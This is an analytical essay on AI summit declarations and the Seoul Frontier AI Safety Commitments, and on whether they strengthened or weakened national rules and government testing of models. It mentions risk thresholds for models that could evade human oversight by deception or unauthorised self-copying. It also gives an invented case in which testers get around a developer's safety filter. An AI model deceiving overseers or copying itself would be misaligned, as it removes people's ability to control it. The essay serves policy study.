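# Whether international AI summit commitments raise safety standards or give way to deregulation

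## How a non-binding summit promise can change national rules

Since 2023 governments have met at international summits on artificial intelligence at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each meeting ended with a summit declaration that governments endorsed, and in Seoul 16 companies also made promises about how they would handle severe risks from their models. None of these texts is legally binding. Binding rules for AI developers come from parliaments, regulators and the institutions of the European Union, and since the first summit those rules have become stricter in some places and looser in others. The question is whether the summits contributed to either change, and how anyone could tell.

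| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | Endorsers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
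| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | Declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI | 58 on the day | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 at first, 91 three days later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | | | | | |
| To be held in 2028 | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | | | | | |

The endorser totals do not all count the same thing. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists countries and the EU, and notes that New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Seoul figures come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). *Paris Summit* (The Brussels Times, 2025) gives 58 countries but includes the African Union Commission among the signatories. The Indian total explicitly combines countries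 and international organisations. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (ThePrint, 2026) gives 88 endorsers, including the US, the UK and China, while *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) gives 91. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, 2026) gives the dates of the Geneva summit, and *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the Swiss president named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

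### The terms in the promises

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. The most important set here is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, or the Seoul commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

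Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. At Bletchley, governments described it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrow systems, built for a particular kind of task, that could do harm on a similar scale. Six months later in Seoul, companies used almost the same wording but left out narrow systems. Under either definition, a model at the frontier this year may fall well behind it next year, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

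A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks and found that they share elements such as limits on use after release, conditions under which the company halts its plans to deploy, and security for model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

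The other parts depend on the risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk beyond which the company may not develop or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The ministers in Seoul suggested that a model might cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

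### Two forerunners from 2023

Companies had made promises of this kind before the Bletchley summit. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and later from eight more. The same year the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, named after the talks that produced it.

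*The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that counts Meta among its donors, compares both documents with the Seoul commitments. (Brookings refers to an OECD code, but the title it gives is nearly that of the Hiroshima one.) According to Brookings, the two documents have much the same content. Developers are to carry out red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm before others find out how. They are also to watermark content so that viewers can tell a machine made it, and to publish fairly detailed reports on what their models can and cannot do. The White House companies also agreed to address and report on the risks of their models more generally.

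Brookings found the Seoul commitments less specific than either forerunner, though all three practices appear in the Seoul text, in one long sentence on "current best practices". Brookings did not find risk thresholds in either of the older documents. If a law of 2025 or 2026 requires red-teaming, Seoul is only one of several places where its drafters could have found the idea. A requirement for risk thresholds would be better evidence of Seoul's influence, though a company could have had thresholds in its own policy before the summit.

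### How a promise can raise standards

A statute on frontier AI needs a definition of who it covers, a duty, and a way to tell whether a company has met that duty. A summit text can supply a draft of each that the companies concerned have already accepted. The Seoul companies, for example, undertook to publish safety frameworks, and making that a legal requirement would take little work. Governments also put "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" on their agenda at Bletchley, and in Seoul ministers recognised that it was their role to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI at home. Neither passage obliges anyone to legislate, and the Bletchley governments added that national approaches may differ. Legislators would also need to revise the borrowed definition, because a company has to know in advance whether a law covers its next model, and it can't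 easily tell that from "as capable as the best".

A promise with no law behind it can also do some good if breaking it is embarrassing, but people must be able to tell when it has been broken. In Seoul the companies promised to publish a specific document, the safety framework, by the next summit in France, so anyone could check who had done it. Researchers have since graded companies on the White House commitments in the same way. The Seoul text also commits the companies "to work toward information sharing", which is so vague that it would be hard to show a company had broken it. The companies also kept the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A company that loosens its framework and gives its reasons has arguably kept its promise, so it faces much less embarrassment.

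Some summit promises lead governments to set up new organisations. British ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models, alongside the Bletchley summit. Leaders in Seoul then declared a shared ambition to build an international network of such institutes. By the autumn of 2024, Brookings counted institutes in seven countries and called them the most concrete outcome of the summit process so far. The institutes are not regulators and cannot forbid anything. Any effect they have on law comes through their expertise, because a parliament can more easily make tests compulsory if somebody in government already knows how to run them. A government can undo much of this by cutting an institute's budget or changing its mission.

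The remaining route is to ease race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to cut precautions because a rival may get ahead. Suppose two developers would both like to spend three more months on testing, but each expects the other to release early and take the customers. Both skip the tests, although both would prefer that neither did. If each could count on the other to wait, the reason to hurry would largely disappear. A joint public promise offers a little of that assurance, and offers more as more rivals sign. The Seoul commitments had a wide range of signatories, including the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

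Each company in Seoul promised to respect thresholds that it would set itself. A developer that has promised to stop at its own threshold therefore does not know whether a rival has set a similar one or will pay attention to it. Shared thresholds would partly solve this problem by giving developers much more assurance about their rivals, which otherwise rests mostly on goodwill. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready before Paris.

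### How a promise can lower them

A summit promise can give legislators a first draft of a law, but it can also give them a reason not to pass one. They can argue that if companies already publish safety frameworks, a statute would add paperwork without improving safety. This argument is reasonable, because the science of testing is young, as the Seoul companies themselves said, and a law that fixes today's methods may require useless tests in three years. But it depends on the companies doing what they promised and continuing to do so once it becomes expensive. That is when a promise and a law differ most, because a government that drops a bill in favor of a voluntary commitment leaves the company free to change the rule.

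Summits may also lower standards by giving governments a place to announce deregulation. They bring together heads of government, company chiefs and a large press corps, which is a very good audience for a government that wants to be seen loosening its rules, particularly if it hopes to reach investors. The wording of the declaration hardly matters in such a case. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". That falls short of deregulation, but it does show that people also come to summits for investment. How much a summit announcement changes is difficult to judge, because the government has usually made its decision beforehand. The announcement can speed up the change and perhaps encourage other governments that were hesitating.

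Even when lawmakers pass a law, a summit can leave the standard lower than it would otherwise have been if they treat a weak voluntary norm as sufficient. In Seoul, companies undertook to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", and left the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold largely to themselves. A statute that copies this arrangement makes the promise binding, which is better than no law but worse than a law requiring independent tests. Evidence that a legislature copied a summit text therefore does not establish whether the summit raised or lowered the standard, because that depends on what the legislature would otherwise have written.

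### Telling influence from coincidence

The simplest test of whether a summit promise changed a national rule is to compare their dates. A summit cannot have produced a rule that was already in force. But a rule that came after a summit proves very little about the summit's influence, since most rules on frontier AI came after the Bletchley Declaration and would have come that late even without the summit.

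Shared wording is better evidence. If a later rule cites the summit text, or uses its phrases where others would have worked as well, its drafters consulted that text. For example, the definition of frontier AI passed from Bletchley to Seoul. The test fails when both texts draw on an older one, so it helps to check the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code before crediting a summit.

The reasons that officials and companies give are also evidence. METR notes, for example, that IBM and Samsung published their documents in response to the Seoul commitments, which is a more direct link than any comparison of phrases. But people have motives for what they say. A minister who hosted a summit will tend to overstate its influence, and one who opposed it may use its ideas without saying where they came from.

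The hardest question, and the source of most disagreements, is what would probably have happened without the summit. According to Brookings, authorities in the US, the EU, Britain and China all stepped up their work on the safety of such systems after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. China brought in substantial rules on generative AI during 2023, and the EU added obligations for general-purpose models to its AI Act, which passed in 2024. The summits grew out of the same alarm, so a law that followed both ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit may be entirely a response to ChatGPT. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but drafts from before the summit offer some evidence, as do the actions of countries that stayed away or declined to sign.

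The cases fall roughly into three groups, depending on the answers. A summit caused a change if the change probably would not have happened without it. It contributed to a change if the change would have happened anyway, but the summit made it happen sooner or in a different form. Otherwise, the summit and the change only coincided.

An invented country, Norvia, shows how the tests work together. In January, after faulty advice from a model closes a hospital ward, a bill on accident reports goes before parliament, where it has a majority. In March, Norvia hosts a summit at which ten developers promise to report serious accidents with their models within 30 days. In November, parliament makes such reports compulsory, with the same deadline. The act defines "serious accident" in the exact words of the summit text, and the minister tells parliament that the companies have already accepted the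 duty and can hardly complain about the cost. The summit therefore supplied a definition and reduced opposition, but Norvia would almost certainly have passed an accident law without it.

If the January bill had instead given companies three days, and members had extended this to 30 because the summit did, the summit would have weakened the law, and the matching wording would be evidence of that. If the minister had withdrawn the bill in April, saying the companies' promise made it unnecessary, the promise would have replaced the law. If the bill had passed with its three days and its own definition, and nobody had mentioned the summit in the debate, its passing after the summit would most likely be a coincidence.

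## The Bletchley summit of November 2023 and government testing of models

### Why Britain called a summit

In March 2023 the British government set out its plans for regulating AI and concluded that rules for large general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would be premature. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on the dangers of those models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the warnings of that spring. In an open letter, researchers and technology executives called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

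The same three executives met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in 2018. But the largest developers wanted this one, so their attendance is weak evidence that they gave anything up.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help criminals with fraud and cyber-attacks. In the most unlikely cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, though nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and some experts thought it would never happen. He objected that only the developers were testing their models, while competition pushed them to build quickly, and said governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also hoped that a country known for safe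 AI would attract jobs and investment.

### What governments agreed in the Declaration

The governments at Bletchley named two main dangers from frontier AI, deliberate misuse and its makers' failure to keep it doing what they intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text published by the UK government also lists more familiar problems, such as bias and the loss of privacy.

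The signatories made modest commitments to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, support an international research network and develop policies at home. They also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, the only item with a date. Companies did not sign the Declaration, but the governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to disclose how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

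Each country kept control of nearly everything a legislator would have to decide. Governments could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. They set no level of capability at which development must stop and gave nobody a right to inspect a model.

The list of signatories was more remarkable than the text. According to Ritchie and colleagues, hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China, while his team thought that any agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody was sure that Beijing would accept, but it did. Ritchie and colleagues call the Declaration, which the US, China and the EU all signed, the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh read it as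 an international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks.

At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause serious harm. This matters for race dynamics because a common argument against precautions is that the other side doesn't believe in the danger and will press on regardless. Officials in Washington and Beijing could now point to their rival's signature, but they had no assurance about what the rival would do, and China was not among the governments that discussed testing on the summit's second day.

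### The safety policies that companies published

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for the summit. Six did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the request covered nine areas, including securing model weights, monitoring misuse and controlling training data. That page also lists a policy from a seventh company, Inflection.

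On the same day officials published a paper of recommended practices, which they said were not "government policy that must be enacted". The most important was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company would state in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will tell if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow down or pause. This closely resembles the risk thresholds and the promise to stop that companies accepted in Seoul seven months later. Brookings found no thresholds in the two forerunners from 2023, so the British paper is a better candidate for the official source of the Seoul terms. But the practice predated the paper. Officials said that several companies were already putting it into action, and Anthropic had published a policy of this kind.

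Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six policies with the government's paper in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, published the results. Fifteen researchers divided the government's paper into 42 practices and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. At least two people checked every score. The maximum score was 84 points, or 100%.

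| Company | Score | Main weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on how it collects and audits training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Short answers; no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on securing model weights and preventing misuse |

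These figures measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have taken a question about training data to mean only its users' data. The method also gives every practice the same weight, so a clear policy on labelling AI-generated images can offset a missing policy on when to pause. The individual answers are more informative than the totals. No company met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought that practice was probably too vague.

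*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was harsher. It judged that none of the policies came close to adequate and faulted the government's list for omitting independent risk assessments.

The summit clearly affected when these documents appeared, since the companies published them together in response to a request with a deadline. Its effect on their content is harder to establish. By the Seoul summit, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted the scaling policies they lacked in October, but both had already been working on them.

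### The origin of the International AI Safety Report

Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), academics would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with advice from a panel of country representatives. Britain would supply the secretariat. The report was not to recommend any policy.

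That last restriction probably made it easier for governments with very different laws to support the project. It also makes any influence on legislation difficult to trace, because there are no recommendations for a parliament to adopt. The first version came out around the Seoul summit, and the full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that legislators on either side of the argument can cite: governments may choose useless measures if they act before the evidence is clear, but may find themselves unprepared if they wait.

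### Two institutes and a statement on testing

The British institute began as a £100 million taskforce, which the government announced in spring 2023 mainly to give the country its own AI models and encourage their use. After Sunak announced the summit, his government turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause, to lead it. On 2 November Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to prepare to test the powerful models expected in 2024 before they were launched.

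The US announced its own institute during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the US and British institutes would work "in lockstep". Both governments have since renamed their institutes, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain's £100 million was far more than the US or the EU gave their equivalents.

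The institutes needed models to test, and on the summit's second day ten countries and the EU met ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and agreed a statement on testing. British ministers presented it as a plan for developers and governments to test new models together before release, but the wording in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is much weaker. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that tests should take place before and after deployment. Nobody promised to provide a particular model, set a minimum testing period or said what should happen if a model failed.

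In a detail of the statement that became important in 2026, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models are developed in the United States. Britain, where few are developed, could expect other governments to plan to share results with it where they could do so safely.

### Access to models from 2024 to 2026

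In spring 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter, summarising a Politico investigation, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute access to their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its strongest model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. The wording of the testing statement made his position easier to defend than the headlines suggested.

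The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, came from tests of models that were already public. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes tests covering cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. Testing a model after its release can inform users and legislators, but it comes too late to affect the release.

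The institute's access to models improved later. Ritchie and colleagues quote Clark as saying that Anthropic gave the institute its model and the testers were "instantly running large-scale tests". By February 2026 the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing. The paper relies on the annual report of the department that ran the institute, so this is partly the government's assessment of its own work. The strongest evidence that the testing promise made particular models safer is that, in at least one reported case, the testers found serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

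The institute also reported in December 2025 that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. (Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier that year had led to a dispute over outside testing, but the critics relied on the Seoul commitments.)

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the US could use. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. An American official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, Mint reported in *White House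 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request does not clearly contradict the 2023 statement, because American officials wanted to test American models first, and governments at Bletchley had given that role to the country of origin. Keeping the results from Britain would be harder to reconcile with the statement, because governments had also planned to share results with countries where companies would deploy the model.

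On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it's unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him cautioning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

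No law requires companies to give the institute this access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee recommended legislation and a separate regulator with powers to delay or prohibit deployment.

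A statute would help with a reluctant company, since Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. It would help less if the US government forbade the company to share the model. The company would then have to stay out of the British market or break American rules, and the British market is probably too small to make breaking them attractive.

### Whether Bletchley changed national rules

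President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. It required developers of models more advanced than any then available to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. The Declaration came too late to cause the order, though the summit, announced in June, could have hastened it. Ritchie and colleagues describe Bletchley as a focal point for governments, above all the US, to set out their positions. But the White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from American companies, and without drafts or testimony from the officials involved, it is safer to treat the timing as coincidence. The summit is more likely to have hastened the decision to create the American institute, which the US announced there.

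The summit's influence on the EU looks even weaker. The European Parliament had added general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, the same month Sunak announced the summit. Negotiators later singled out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", initially those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Bletchley governments never set a measurable threshold of this kind. The Act passed in March 2024, after a legislative process that began well before Bletchley.

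In Britain, the argument is about the lack of an AI law. The strongest argument that the summit raised standards starts with the expertise the institute gave the government. Sunak presented testing as a step towards regulation, telling reporters that the government needed to be able to evaluate models before it could regulate them (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Three months later, his government wrote that it expected all countries eventually to want targeted mandatory measures for the most capable systems, which went further than its position of March 2023. The institute has since found flaws that developers repaired, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Bletchley built on a taskforce that already existed and had funding, but it gave the government a reason to make the body permanent and brought it partners abroad.

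The best argument that the summit postponed British law is Sunak's own reasoning. In his October speech he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", asked how anyone could write laws for something not yet fully understood, and offered government testing "instead". On the summit's second day his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI legislation in the coming session of Parliament. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's premise "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its risks. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, wanted binding requirements and accused Sunak of inaction.

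The dates weaken this second case. The government had rejected rules for general-purpose models in March 2023, before it planned a summit, so there was no bill for Bletchley to displace. The summit also does not easily explain why Labour failed to pass binding rules for the most powerful developers after promising them and winning the 2024 election. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from the US.

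The testing arrangement may have added to the government's reluctance to legislate, because the government depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models and so had a reason not to antagonise them. No minister appears to have given this as a reason for delay. The summit gave Sunak a respectable answer to people who wanted a law, which may have eased the pressure on him, but he would very probably have declined to legislate anyway.

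## The Seoul summit of May 2024 and the companies' safety commitments

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Sixteen companies agreed to a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whereas before Bletchley companies had responded to a British request with their own individual policies. Each of the 16 promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

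### The signatories

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

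Britain published the names of the four later signatories on the Friday before the Paris summit opened on Monday, which left those companies a weekend to meet the deadline. They raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free model had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall, did not sign. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 companies have published a safety framework.

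A company's home country matters because the commitments give a role to its "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. For most signatories that is the United States. Britain helped to secure the promises, but the only signatory based there is Google DeepMind, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists together with its American parent. A promise to consult home governments therefore does little for the British government.

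Technology companies also issued the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) on the summit's second day. This is a separate document about safety, innovation and inclusivity, which people easily confuse with the safety commitments.

### What the companies promised in paragraphs I to VIII

The copy of the commitments in AGORA has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: managing risks, being accountable and being transparent. An opening passage adds general good practices, such as encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities and guarding model weights against the company's own staff.

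In paragraph I, the companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release. They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They promise to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". This fits poorly with their later promise to stop developing and releasing dangerous models, because a company that first measures a danger after training has already developed the model.

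Under Paragraph II, each company must state the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, check whether a model has crossed it, and monitor how close the model is. It should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or other factors.

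This freedom makes the thresholds hard to compare. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds. A company can set a limit on the probability and severity of harm, name a capability and the safeguards that would make it acceptable, or draw a red line that rules out a capability whatever the safeguards. If one signatory limits the probability of a mass-casualty attack and another names a biological capability, both comply with the commitments, and an outsider can't easily tell which threshold is stricter.

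Under paragraph III the companies explain how they will find and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. In paragraph IV they promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can keep the risk that low. In paragraph V they promise to keep investing in these measures and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards.

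Only paragraph VI covers accountability. In it, each company agrees to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work and to keep reviewing its internal arrangements. The last two paragraphs cover transparency. Under paragraph VII, each company agrees to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, with two exceptions. Under paragraph VIII, it agrees to explain how governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

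### An invented model under paragraphs I to IV

Suppose a developer called Larkfield worries that a model it is training could help people make biological weapons. Paragraph II calls for a threshold, so Larkfield designs an experiment. Biology students work through a simulated weapons project with harmless materials, some using the model and some using only a search engine. Larkfield publishes a rule that a model crosses the threshold if the students who use it complete at least twice as many steps correctly as the others. It asks its government for comments and adopts about half of them. Larkfield alone decides which dangers get a threshold, what kind to use and where to set it.

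After training Heron, Larkfield runs the experiment, because paragraph I calls for an assessment before release. Students with a search engine complete 25% of the steps correctly, and students with Heron complete 60%. That is 2.4 times as many, so Heron has crossed the threshold. Larkfield alone decides who takes part, how long they get and whether anyone outside the company repeats the test. With less able students or a shorter test, the ratio might have been 1.8, and Heron would have stayed below the threshold.

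Larkfield now needs a safeguard under paragraph III. It adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and in a second run the students with Heron complete 35% of the steps, only 1.4 times as many as the others. Larkfield also lets a government institute test the filter, and the institute's testers get around it in two days. With their trick, the students complete 55% of the steps again. Larkfield should consider this result "as appropriate". It concludes that very few people would find the trick and leaves the filter as it is. Here too, Larkfield alone decides which safeguard to use, how much weight to give the institute's finding, and whether the filter is good enough.

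Paragraph IV covers the decision to release Heron. Larkfield alone judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and releases the model. If it had judged the risk to be too high, it would have had to improve the filter or withhold Heron. But Larkfield alone would also have decided whether safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold or its engineers just hadn't found the right ones yet. Meanwhile, it could have kept developing Heron on secure servers, arguing that a model poses little risk if nobody outside the company can use it.

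If Larkfield had set its threshold at three times as many steps, Heron would have passed without any filter, and the company would still have kept its promises. Publishing the threshold beforehand does restrain the company somewhat. Larkfield can't quietly raise its announced limit from twice as many steps to three times after it sees the results. It would have to publish the change and give a reason, and journalists and rivals would probably notice the timing.

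### How far the qualifying phrases reach

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the input of home governments on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments. By default, the company decides what is appropriate. Some flexibility is sensible, since consulting a government would achieve little if nobody on its staff understood biological risks. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a company that never consulted its government could say it had never found consultation appropriate.

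Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information for two reasons. The first is that publication would increase risk, which is reasonable, because a full account of Larkfield's experiment might teach somebody how to make a weapon. The second is that publication would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". As written, this is narrower than an ordinary right to keep trade secrets, because a company would have to publish even sensitive information if the public gained enough from it. But the company itself weighs its loss against the public's gain, and outsiders can't check the result without seeing what it withheld. The company should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government, again as appropriate.

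The most far-reaching qualification, placed before the numbered paragraphs, is that the companies' approaches "may evolve" because the science is still developing, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. As the clause is worded, paragraphs I to VIII are the approaches, and only the three outcomes are fixed. Read literally, the clause would allow a company to drop paragraph IV's promise to stop and still claim to be managing its risks effectively, which is the first outcome.

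The clause can also be read more strictly. It gives the state of the science as the reason for flexibility, so it arguably lets a company adopt a better test or correct a threshold, but not drop a promise because a rival has got ahead. Nobody has the authority to settle the matter, which became more important in practice once developers began to revise their promises to stop. The companies valued the flexibility. In the British announcement, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

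### No verifier, penalty or complaints procedure

The commitments give no institution the job of receiving the companies' frameworks, judging whether they are adequate or checking whether the companies follow them. They also set no penalty for a company that breaks a promise, not even removal from the list of signatories. Employees and members of the public who believe that a company has ignored its own threshold have nowhere to take a complaint.

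The second outcome calls for companies to be "accountable", but paragraph VI covers only their internal arrangements and does not specify whom they answer to. Paragraph VIII comes closest to requiring outside checks, but it commits companies only to explaining how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company could keep that promise by stating that nobody outside it checks anything.

Researchers have done some of the checking without being asked. METR keeps a public list of frameworks, with a warning that inclusion is not an endorsement. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the twelve frameworks that companies published after the summit. Such researchers depend on what companies choose to publish, so they can tell that a framework has no threshold for cyber-attacks, for example, but not whether a company ran its tests properly.

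These gaps would matter less if the commitments were only a step towards law, and several people presented them that way. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that began at Bletchley, said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also spoke in favour of effective regulation. The UK government selected these remarks for a press release published with the commitments, so they are poor evidence of what companies told ministers in private. Still, they count against the idea that companies openly offered the commitments as a substitute for law at the time.

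### What governments agreed in Seoul

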